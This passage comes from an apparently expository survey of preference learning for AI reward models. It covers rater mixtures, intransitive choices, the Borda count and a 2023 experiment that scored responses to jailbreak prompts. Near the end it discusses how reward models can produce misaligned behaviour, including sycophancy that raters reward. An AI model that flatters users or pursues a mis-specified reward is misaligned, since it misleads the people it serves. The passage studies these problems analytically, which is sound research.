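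Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that even pairwise labels are generically enough to identify two types when there are at least five options. With n options, each type has n − 1 free scores, and the types' shares add one more unknown. Four options are too few because they give seven unknowns and only six percentages, while five give nine unknowns and ten percentages. To show that the solution is almost always unique, Zhang and colleagues write the model as polynomial equations. They use software to check that one particular case has a single solution, apart from swapping the two types, and then prove that almost every other case does too.

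One exception is a population of two equally common rater types with exactly opposite scores, like the weight vectors β and −β earlier. Populations near an exception are identifiable but very hard to estimate. Suppose 51 percent of raters give three options scores of 2, 1 and 0, and 49 percent give them 0, 1 and 2. The pooled labels then split 50.5 to 49.5 between neighbouring options and 50.8 to 49.2 between the outer two. A single type that matched the neighbouring pairs would split the outer pair 50.9 to 49.1. Distinguishing the two types from the single type takes more than a million labels on each of the three pairs.

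### Why three options work when two do not

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the analyst knows each response's features, but they allow weights to have any distribution, with any number of types. Their negative result for pairs and their positive result for choices among three both depend on how utilities become probabilities. If t is a rater's lead for the first of two responses, the rater picks it with probability

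$$\sigma(t)=\frac12+\frac{t}{4}-\frac{t^3}{48}+\dots$$

The series has no squared term or any other even power, so averaging it over raters gives no information about the variance of their leads. With three options, let $v_i$ be the utility of option i minus the average utility of the three. For small differences, the probability of choosing i is about

$$\frac13\left(1+v_i+\frac{v_i^2}{2}-\frac{v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2}{6}\right).$$

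The squared terms remain, so the average over raters depends on how much the raters vary. For the compromise c in population S, $v_i$ is zero for every rater, so only the last term matters. This is why c wins less than a third of the time.

The positive theorem comes from a 2012 paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It proves that one choice per rater from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights, under four conditions:

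- The noise is logistic.
- Raters' weights are unrelated to the responses they see.
- The features of every option can vary in all directions around zero.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's moments (its average, its variance and the higher equivalents) determine it.

For normally distributed utilities, the theorem of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also uses choices among three, but it needs no known features.

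Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user chose once from either two or three phrases. An algorithm alternated between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. The table gives the percentage of each personality's choices that the methods predicted correctly, using whichever model suited that personality best.

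| Training data | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, choices from two | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Separate models, choices from two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Separate models, choices from three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Using choices from three options instead of two improved results for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models trained with known types remained. Some of the gain may also come from each choice ruling out two options instead of one.

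### Averages, inequality and strength of feeling

Some decisions can be made without knowing the whole distribution of raters' weights. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one pairwise label per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, provided that the features are known, each rater's weight vector has length 1, and the researcher can choose pairs that differ in any direction.

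The proof assumes that the difference q between the two responses points in a random direction. A rater with weights w prefers the first response whenever w·q > 0. If we add up the directions in which a rater prefers the first response, the parts perpendicular to w cancel, leaving a vector that points along w. Doing the same for the whole population gives the average weight vector.

The average does not show how unequally a response pleases people. Average utility minus a penalty for each standard deviation between raters does. In population S, response a is worth 2 to half the raters and 0 to the rest, while response c is worth 1 to everyone. Both average 1, but with a penalty of 0.5, a scores 0.5 and c scores 1. In population H, everyone values both at 1, so they tie. Choosing the fairer response therefore requires knowing the spread, and Ge and colleagues prove that single pairwise labels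 do not identify it. Two labels from each rater, on different pairs, identify the whole distribution of weights. Single labels give the odd moments, and multiplying each rater's two answers gives the even ones.

These theorems seem to contradict each other until one compares their assumptions:

| Source | Data from each rater | Main assumptions | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues | One pairwise label | Answers to different pairs need not be related | Only the percentages |
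| Zhang and colleagues | One pairwise label | Two types, at least five options | Both types, with rare exceptions |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One pairwise label | Known features, any distribution of weights | Not the distribution |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice from three | Known features that vary freely | The whole distribution |
| Ge and colleagues | One pairwise label | Known features, weights of length 1 | The average weights |
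| Ge and colleagues | Two pairwise labels | Known features, weights of length 1 | The whole distribution |

Zhang and colleagues get more from pairwise labels than Saravanan and colleagues because they assume that each type has one set of scores for all pairs, so the percentages on different pairs constrain one another. Zhang and colleagues also allow only two types, which lets them get more than Chidambaram and colleagues do. If the number of types is not limited, rivals are normal unless all raters' weights lie within one half of the globe, as the earlier results for known criteria require.

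*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that anonymous preferences cannot reveal average reward, whereas Ge and colleagues recover average utility from them by assuming that every rater's weight vector has the same length. Without that assumption, two-thirds of raters might favour response A by 1.05 while one-third favour B by 4. With logistic noise the labels would split evenly, just as they would if nobody had a preference, but average utility would favour B by 0.63. Assuming equal lengths rules out such differences in strength of feeling, at least across the full range of responses.

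Another option is to ask raters how strongly they feel. Ge and colleagues prove that a single graded answer, recording only whether the strength of a rater's preference exceeds some threshold, identifies the whole distribution for almost any threshold. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the time a rater takes to answer can also indicate strength of preference. But Ge and colleagues' theorem requires all raters to use the same threshold. If some raters say "strongly" more readily than others, the analyst will mistake this difference in wording for a difference in feeling.

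## Raters who do not add their criteria up

Nearly every result so far assumes that a rater scores each response by adding up weighted criteria, then compares the scores. Raters may instead compare responses criterion by criterion, ignore small differences or be unable to decide. Some of these habits can be detected from the labels, but others produce the same labels as adding would.

### Five other rules

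Instead of adding, a rater could choose between responses x and y in any of these ways:

- *Majority of criteria.* The rater prefers the response that is better on more criteria, whatever the size of the leads.
- *Lexicographic order.* The rater compares the responses on the most important criterion, and looks at the next one only if they tie.
- *Threshold rule.* A lead on the most important criterion counts only if it exceeds some amount ε. Otherwise the next criterion decides.
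- *Attention to a subset.* The rater adds up weighted leads, but only on the criteria noticed in that pair.
- *Unresolved conflict.* The rater keeps the evidence for x apart from the evidence for y, and has no preference unless one clearly outweighs the other.

A rater who ranks criteria lexicographically can make the same choices as one who adds up weighted criteria. If three criteria have whole-number levels from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 reproduce every lexicographic choice, because a one-level lead on the first criterion adds 121, while the largest possible leads on the other two add only 120 (110 + 10). A rater who always considers the same subset of criteria also fits an additive model, with zero weight on the ignored criteria.

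Going by the majority of criteria is different. Suppose three responses rank as follows:

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a rater prefers x to y because x is more accurate and warmer, y to z because y is more accurate and briefer, and z to x because z is warmer and briefer. No model that gives each response a single score can reproduce this cycle, whether or not the score is a weighted sum, because x would have to score higher than y, y higher than z, and z higher than x. If the rater makes each of these choices 80 percent of the time, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

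A threshold rule can also produce cycles. For example, a rater might ignore accuracy leads of up to 3 percentage points and choose the warmer response in those cases. If three responses have accuracies of 80, 83 and 86 percent and warmth levels of 6, 4 and 2, the first beats the second on warmth, the second beats the third on warmth, and the third beats the first on accuracy.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, put such rules into one family. The rater prefers x to y if

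$$\sum_k \varphi_k\big(v_k(x_k)-v_k(y_k)\big) > 0,$$

where $v_k$ is the value function for criterion k and the increasing function $\varphi_k$ turns a lead into an advantage. If every $\varphi_k$ is a straight line, this is the additive model. The majority and threshold rules are limiting cases in which $\varphi_k$ is a step. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, the rule avoids cycles only if every $\varphi_k$ is a straight line. With two criteria, it is enough that both functions have the same shape up to a change of unit. A rater with three criteria who gives large leads on one of them less than proportional credit will therefore have a cycle somewhere, though perhaps only among responses that nobody compares.

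### How common are cycles within one person?

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by many criteria will have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. In his experiment, 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners' intelligence, looks and wealth formed a pattern like the one in the table. Seventeen students gave circular answers, all in the direction expected if they chose whichever partner was better on most criteria. Tossing a coin for each pair would also give circular answers a quarter of the time, but equally often in each direction. But each student judged each pair only once, so the answers do not show whether anyone's preferences were consistently circular.

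Tversky set out to produce cycles reliably rather than to measure how common they are. His first experiment used five gambles, with prizes falling from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The chances were shown only as sectors of a disc, which made those of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to choose the larger prize between neighbours but the better chance between the two extremes. Over five weeks, each of the eight judged every pair 20 times.

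Six of the eight students violated *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if someone chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Tversky counted five of these violations as statistically significant. One student chose each gamble over the one with the next smaller prize at least 75 percent of the time, but chose the gamble with the largest prize over the one with the smallest only 15 percent of the time.

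The second experiment concerned college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15 and set the differences between applicants to match each student's apparent threshold. Circular choices made up 30.7 percent of the applicant triples, compared with 19.9 percent expected under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2 percent under the threshold rule. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular.

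Researchers have since disputed what these percentages mean. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Because the classroom changes, the adviser chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although every choice follows a ranking by distance. A rater who judges x, y and z by accuracy, warmth or brevity, picked at random each time, produces the same percentages. So do three raters who each care about only one of these criteria. A cycle in pooled labels is therefore poor evidence that anyone has circular preferences.

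If every choice comes from some ranking, the percentages must still obey

$$P(x \succ y)+P(y \succ z)-P(x \succ z)\le 1,$$

because anyone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. The adviser's choices just meet this limit. Those of Tversky's student exceed it for the first, third and fifth gambles, where the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with 20 choices per pair, this sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so the excess could be chance.

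Regenwetter and colleagues report that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the gambles in 1985 with a more suitable test and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of rankings. They tested such mixtures on 107 sets of choices pooled across people. Twelve sets broke the limits that such mixtures impose, four of them significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce. *Risky decision making* adds that mixtures of transitive preferences with occasional errors can also explain data that others had taken as evidence of cycles.

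Tversky's experiments make it plausible that some people use threshold rules when options are finely spaced and one criterion is hard to read, but give little reason to expect many cycles under other conditions. When Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles, 13 met the screening criterion with the original spacing, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart.

### Reward, attention and defaults

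Even a rater who adds can produce cycles by noticing different things in different pairs. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of preferring response i to response j as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

R is the value the rater would give a response after considering everything relevant, which Xing calls its reward. The multiplier β, which cannot be negative, is the attention that the difference receives. The default η covers influences unrelated to reward, such as a habit of choosing the first response shown. Very different combinations give the same percentage. For example, if raters choose a response 62 percent of the time, the log-odds are 0.5, which could arise in any of these ways:

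| Explanation | Reward difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, and easy to see | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Much better, but hard to see | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Worse, but favoured by habit | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the percentages exactly. Without further restrictions, the labels therefore reveal nothing about reward. Three restrictions help to different degrees:

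- If attention is equal for all pairs and every default is zero, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and its scores give the rewards up to a unit and a constant.
- If the defaults are zero but attention varies, an uneven split shows which response has the higher reward, but not by how much. An even split shows nothing, because the difference may have received no attention.
- If attention is equal and each default is a difference between two responses' superficial appeal, the Bradley–Terry model again fits perfectly, but each score is a mixture of reward and appeal. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the defaults are zero.

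Better data collection can justify some of these restrictions. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes a constant preference for the first position, but not a preference for long responses. Response times may help with attention. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a task where the true difference is known. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the time taken gave 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same relationship may not hold for judgments of text, where a rater may quickly pick a response without noticing its hidden flaw.

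Unequal attention can also make a Bradley–Terry model rank options in the wrong order. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to each of the others 60 percent of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see, but they prefer B to C 88 percent of the time. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first, although A has the highest reward and wins both of its comparisons.

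Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. The cyclic part of the log-odds, which no scores can represent, made up 4.2 percent of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average and would rarely produce as much as 4.2 percent (p = 0.008). When Xing counted ties as half wins, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06). The votes come from many users and prompts, so disagreement between users could have caused the cycles even if every user was fully attentive.

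### Raters who cannot decide

An additive model can treat a rater who is torn between two strong considerations the same as one who sees no difference between the options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish these cases by separately adding up the weighted leads in favour of the first option, $s^+$, and those in favour of the second, $s^-$. The rater is indifferent if the total $s^+ + s^-$ is below a threshold. Otherwise, the rater is in conflict if the gap $|s^+ - s^-|$ is less than a set fraction of the total.

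Suppose both the threshold and the fraction are 0.25. If the first response is better on accuracy by 0.6 and the second is better on warmth by 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the total is 1.1, so the rater is in conflict. If the first is better on accuracy by 0.1 and nothing else differs, the gap is again 0.1 but the total is only 0.1, so the rater is indifferent. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same probability.

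People seem to have trouble deciding. Flanigan and Si coded interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as hedging or going back and forth, and eight did on at least two choices.

Flanigan and Si tested how forced answers affect the estimates by simulating people with five known criteria and 40 random sets of weights. When undecided, these people tossed a coin, went by their most important decisive criterion, or chose the candidate most like themselves. A learner that assumed Bradley–Terry choices then got the weights wrong by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Going by the most important criterion inflated that criterion's weight, and favouring similar candidates shifted the weights toward the person's own features.

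Letting people report indecision avoided this problem and also sped up learning. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the five weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people always chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and 0.34 when the learner discarded the questions people could not answer. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the evidence on the two sides is nearly balanced or that there is little of it, whereas a choice shows only which side has more. A single "can't decide" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference.

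These gains depend on people reporting indecision only when they feel it, but real raters might use the option to save effort. The learner also picked its questions to be informative, so the gain might be smaller on randomly chosen pairs. Ideal forced answers worked better when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

### "Incomparable" as an answer

We saw earlier that abstentions in anonymous labels show how often raters have no strict preference. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask whether the answer "incomparable" can also reveal the hidden criteria behind a conflict. They assume that the analyst knows each option's features and the number of criteria d, but not how the features determine the utility on each criterion. Let $\delta_k$ be the first option's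 lead on criterion k, S the sum of the leads, and

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k (\delta_k - S/d)^2}$$

their spread. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | S/2 |
| Second is better | −S/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γD + β |

With one criterion and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the probabilities depend on the leads only through S and D. If the comparisons are varied enough, they identify the options' total utility for any number of criteria, but the information they give about the separate criteria depends on how many there are.

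With two criteria, the answers identify both criteria except for which is which and the scale of the conflict. The criteria can be swapped because leads of (3, −1) and (−1, 3) have the same sum and spread. The scale is undetermined because doubling all the spreads and halving γ changes nothing. With three criteria, all the leads that share a sum and a spread lie on a circle. The axes can then rotate, as they could when we inferred factors from many raters, so infinitely many sets of criteria fit the answers equally well.

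This limits what a developer can do with the result. With two criteria, any behaviour that is best for some weighting of the learned criteria is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, some of these behaviours may be slightly worse than an alternative on every true criterion. Drago and colleagues call their guarantees vacuous above three criteria, which overstates the problem a little. The behaviour with the highest total utility is still correct, and so are the best behaviours for weightings close enough to equal, but the range of such weightings shrinks as criteria are added.

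The model also fails with four criteria, because no value of γ meets two conditions it should satisfy. First, if an option is far ahead on three criteria and equally far behind on the fourth, "incomparable" should be the most likely answer. With leads of (t, t, t, −t), S/2 is t and D is √3t, so γ must exceed 1/√3 for this to hold when t is large. Second, if an option is far ahead on one criterion and barely ahead on the rest, the rater should clearly prefer it. With leads close to (t, 0, 0, 0), S/2 is t/2 and D is √3t/2, so γ must be less than 1/√3. With three criteria, any γ between about 0.31 and 0.61 meets both conditions.

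The clash occurs because D measures how unequal the leads are, not whether they point in opposite directions. Another formula might avoid the clash. Drago and colleagues suspect that any model with these four answers can identify only a limited number of criteria, but have not proved it.

### Priorities about a whole rule

All these models assume that a rater can judge each case separately, but some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. For example, someone may want an assistant to use men and women equally often in its examples, and they can't tell whether it does by comparing two replies to one prompt.

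Flanigan and Si give a small example. A rule must assign two equal goods, one at a time, to Ana or Ben. A person who wants equality gives a value of 1 to the two rules that give Ana and Ben one good each, and 0 to the two rules that give both goods to the same person. This person is then asked who should get the first good. If the second goes to Ben, giving the first to Ana is better by 1. If the second goes to Ana, giving the first to Ben is better by 1. A person who treats both possibilities alike therefore has no reason to favour either answer. The same is true for the second good.

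Suppose this person puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on favouring family, and Ana is a relative. Equality cancels out of every answer, so all the answers lean towards Ana. A learner that treats the cases separately learns to give Ana both goods. Giving her both scores 0.10 under the person's own weights, while giving each recipient one good scores 0.95.

Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority cancels in this way on every comparison, any weight on it from 0 up to but not including 1 fits the answers equally well, whatever the shape of the noise. The remaining priorities keep their proportions, and the change in their overall strength looks like a change in noise, so more data or a better learner would not help.

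Priorities that only partly cancel can mislead a learner in another way. Suppose a rater wants Ana to get 55 percent of the goods and Ben 45 percent. Giving both goods to Ben misses this target by more than giving both to Ana does, so each answer leans slightly towards Ana. A learner that treats the cases separately again gives Ana everything, although giving each person one good would come much closer to the target.

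The proof assumes that the rater weighs the possible decisions in other cases symmetrically. A rater who knows that Ben is getting the second good can answer "Ana". Describing the other decisions to raters, or asking them to compare whole rules, would therefore reveal a preference for equality that separate comparisons miss.

### When an additive model is good enough

A common reply is that additive models often predict choices well even if people don't add. A simple example partly supports this. Suppose a rater picks the option that leads on at least two of three criteria, and the leads are independent and follow the same normal distribution. An equally weighted sum then predicts 84 percent of the rater's choices, including all of them when the three criteria agree and 78 percent when they split two to one. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison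 relative to the observed percentages, and part of that loss was sampling noise.

The simulations by Flanigan and Si show where this reply fails. They used the weights learned from forced answers to choose among five candidates, and measured the loss as a share of the utility gap between the best and worst choices.

| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
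| Went by the most important decisive criterion | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

An additive model is therefore good enough for predicting choices between responses like those in the data, or for choosing among them when only the average result matters. It is not enough for learning the rater's real priorities from the weights, or for making good decisions in rare cases where strong criteria conflict. High accuracy on randomly chosen pairs can hide these failures because the criteria agree in many of those pairs. Testing the model separately on pairs where they conflict would expose some of the errors, but it requires knowing the criterion levels. For priorities about a whole rule, even perfect accuracy on every pair does not show that the model has them right, since the learner that gave Ana both goods predicted all the answers correctly.

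## What a scalar reward model learns from overall labels

Developers use a reward model's score both to predict labels and to decide what a language model should write. For the second purpose they seek out the highest-scoring responses, so the model's rare errors matter much more than they would if it only predicted labels. When raters differ or their criteria conflict, the score need not match any rater's utility or the average of their utilities.

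### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

We saw earlier that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, training looks for the closest one. To make "closest" precise, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the training loss equals a constant plus the average, over the compared pairs, of

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Here p is the true share of labels favoring the first response and q is the share the model predicts. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which is zero when they agree and grows as they move apart. Fitting a reward model therefore projects the observed percentages onto the Bradley–Terry family.

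A pair that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much in this average, so the same raters can produce different scores if a developer shows them different pairs. More labels on the same mix of pairs only bring the model closer to its projection. Pukdee and colleagues simulated labels that no Bradley–Terry model could fit and increased the number of labels from 128 to 131,072. The typical distance from the projected scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the predicted percentages were still off by 6.6 points on average. When a Bradley–Terry model could fit the labels, that error was 2.8 points.

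How fast the scores improve depends on margins and connectivity. A margin is the gap between two responses' target scores, and a small error is less likely to reverse a large gap. Connectivity is high if rival reward functions that disagree about the responses a developer cares about also disagree on the pairs that raters compared. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

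They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, after another reward model had relabelled the pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
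| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but scores higher than the two safety datasets, which cover fewer of the differences that matter in the test. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF scores slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ, the projection's fitted scores rank options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its probability of beating another option, averaged over all the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn equally often, and a separate score for every option.

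At the best fit, changing one option's score slightly does not change the loss. This gives, for each option a,

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(s_a-s_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c),$$

so the wins that the model predicts for a must equal the wins that a really gets. Now suppose that a wins more than b but has a score no higher than b's. The model then predicts that a does no better than b against any third option, and no better than even against b itself. The predicted total for a is thus no larger than the total for b, which contradicts the equation. The option with more wins must therefore have the higher score.

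If one option never loses, its best-fitting score is infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order of the options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

If raters choose without noise, an option's Borda count is also its average percentile across raters, where each rater's percentile for the option is the share of options they rank below it. A rater for whom the option would be life-changing adds no more to its count than a rater who finds it slightly better than the rest.

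Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns from the labels to leave the grant out, although mentioning it would slightly inconvenience most users and greatly help a few.

### When the order departs from average utility

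Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer response x by 3 units of utility and 40 percent prefer response y by 6, with logistic noise. The first group chooses x 95.3 percent of the time and the second group 0.2 percent, so 57 percent of the pooled labels favour x. The fitted reward model scores x 0.29 higher than y. But y's average utility is 0.6 higher than x's, because 0.4 × 6 is more than 0.6 × 3. Once a group almost always chooses the same response, a stronger preference for it hardly changes the labels.

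With weaker preferences the problem can disappear. If the two groups' leads are 0.3 and 0.6 instead, only 49 percent of labels favour x, so the labels side with average utility. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, and averaging probabilities there is nearly the same as averaging utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) turns this into a guarantee. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each rater's log-odds are β times the difference in utility, the highest average utility available is at most

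$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner. This factor is 1.17 when β is 1 and 6.4 when β is 5.

The ranking can also depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose three raters rank three responses a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. With only a and b in the data, 60 percent of labels favour a, so a scores higher. Adding c changes the result:

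| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Response b now comes first, and the model predicts that a beats b only 42 percent of the time, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists both effects among the known weaknesses of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other head to head and can change its winner when near-duplicates of one option are added.

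If the first three raters value *a* highly enough, *a* also has the highest average utility. The majority then agrees with average utility on every pair, but the fitted order still disagrees with both on at least one pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

These results assume equal numbers of labels on each pair. If raters compare a with b more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, a returns to first place. The winner therefore depends partly on how often each pair is sampled, which is unrelated to anyone's preferences.

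The same problem can arise with a single set of preferences when a language model must use one strategy for several kinds of question. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), strategy A is best on two of three questions and worst on the third, B is worst on those two and best on the third, and C is second on all three. The Borda count gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each question, so A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. Suppose A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C then has a higher total value than A, 2.3 compared with 2, but the Borda count still selects A.

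The learned order matches average utility if the raters' departures from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution, under mild conditions on its shape. This assumption is close to Thurstone's Case V, and it fails when raters weigh shared criteria differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss would not solve the general problem.

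The Borda theorem is an idealisation for language models. Most datasets compare only a few responses to each prompt, and one network scores all the responses, so it cannot match each response's wins separately.

### The jailbreak experiment of 2023

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had released the year before. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. A model trained on the combined data is not given the criterion each rater used.

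Each reward model scored pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model gave the harmful response the higher score. A second measure was how often each model agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
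|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a model that gives each response a distribution of scores. A response's cautious score is the value that its score exceeds 99 percent of the time, so responses that are good on one criterion and terrible on the other get low cautious scores. Using the cautious score roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the scalar model, but lowered accuracy by two points.

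The experiment shows that mixing two criteria in one set of labels can weaken a safety criterion. It does not establish that the Borda count is the cause, since almost any compromise between the two sets of labels would give a jailbreak rate between 3.7 and 52.4 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also did not train chatbots with these rewards. A second version of their model assumes that each distribution is normal and that the scores of different responses are uncorrelated, as in Thurstone's Case III. The spreads it estimates depend on these assumptions.

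### One rater and two criteria that move together

A scalar reward can be wrong even when all raters agree. Suppose a single rater gives accuracy and warmth a weight of 0.5 each, and in every training pair one response is better by the same number of points on both. If that lead is two points, the rater's utility for the two responses differs by 2. The difference is also 2 under a reward that counts only accuracy or only warmth. All three rewards therefore assign the same probability to any given label.

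They disagree about responses in which accuracy and warmth come apart:

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Accuracy alone | Warmth alone | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert but curt | 8 | 2 | **8** | 2 | 5 |
| Kind but mistaken | 2 | 8 | 2 | **8** | 5 |
| Good at both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

Each reward ranks a different response highest, shown in bold, and only the last one ranks the rater's favourite highest. A reward equal to twice the accuracy minus the warmth also fits the labels, but it gives the colder of two equally accurate responses a higher score.

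This is the spanning condition from the theory of known criteria, applied to training data. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the connectivity measure used by Pukdee and colleagues is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is zero here, so their bound gives no guarantee.

The choice between the rewards must then depend on something other than the labels. Suppose training favours small coefficients, as it often does. If the network represents accuracy and warmth on the same scale, the smallest coefficients that fit give the criteria equal weight. If it represents warmth on a scale ten times as large, the smallest coefficients put 99 percent of the weight on warmth, even though the rater's preferences are the same.

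### From non-identification to misalignment

The example suggests an argument that training on overall labels can produce a misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what people want:

1. An overall label depends only on a response's total value, not on what each criterion contributes.
2. The training pairs do not separate the criteria, so rewards with different weights fit the labels equally well.
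3. Optimisation leads to responses outside the range of the training data, where these rewards disagree.
4. The model may therefore sacrifice a criterion that raters care about.

The conclusion is only that this may happen, since the fitted reward could be the right one by luck or because training favours it.

Premise 1 holds for a single label, but many labels on varied pairs can identify the weights, so the argument depends on premise 2. The argument also omits another cause of the same failure, in which the labels identify the weights but the raters themselves reward something undesirable. For example, raters may enjoy *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users regardless of the truth.

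*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a clear example of this second route. Its reward model scores each response on named criteria and fits their weights to preference labels from Gemma, a language model told to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight on it was positive. Scoring the criteria separately revealed this problem but did not fix it. The paper proposes forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviour.

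### Length, hedging and agreement

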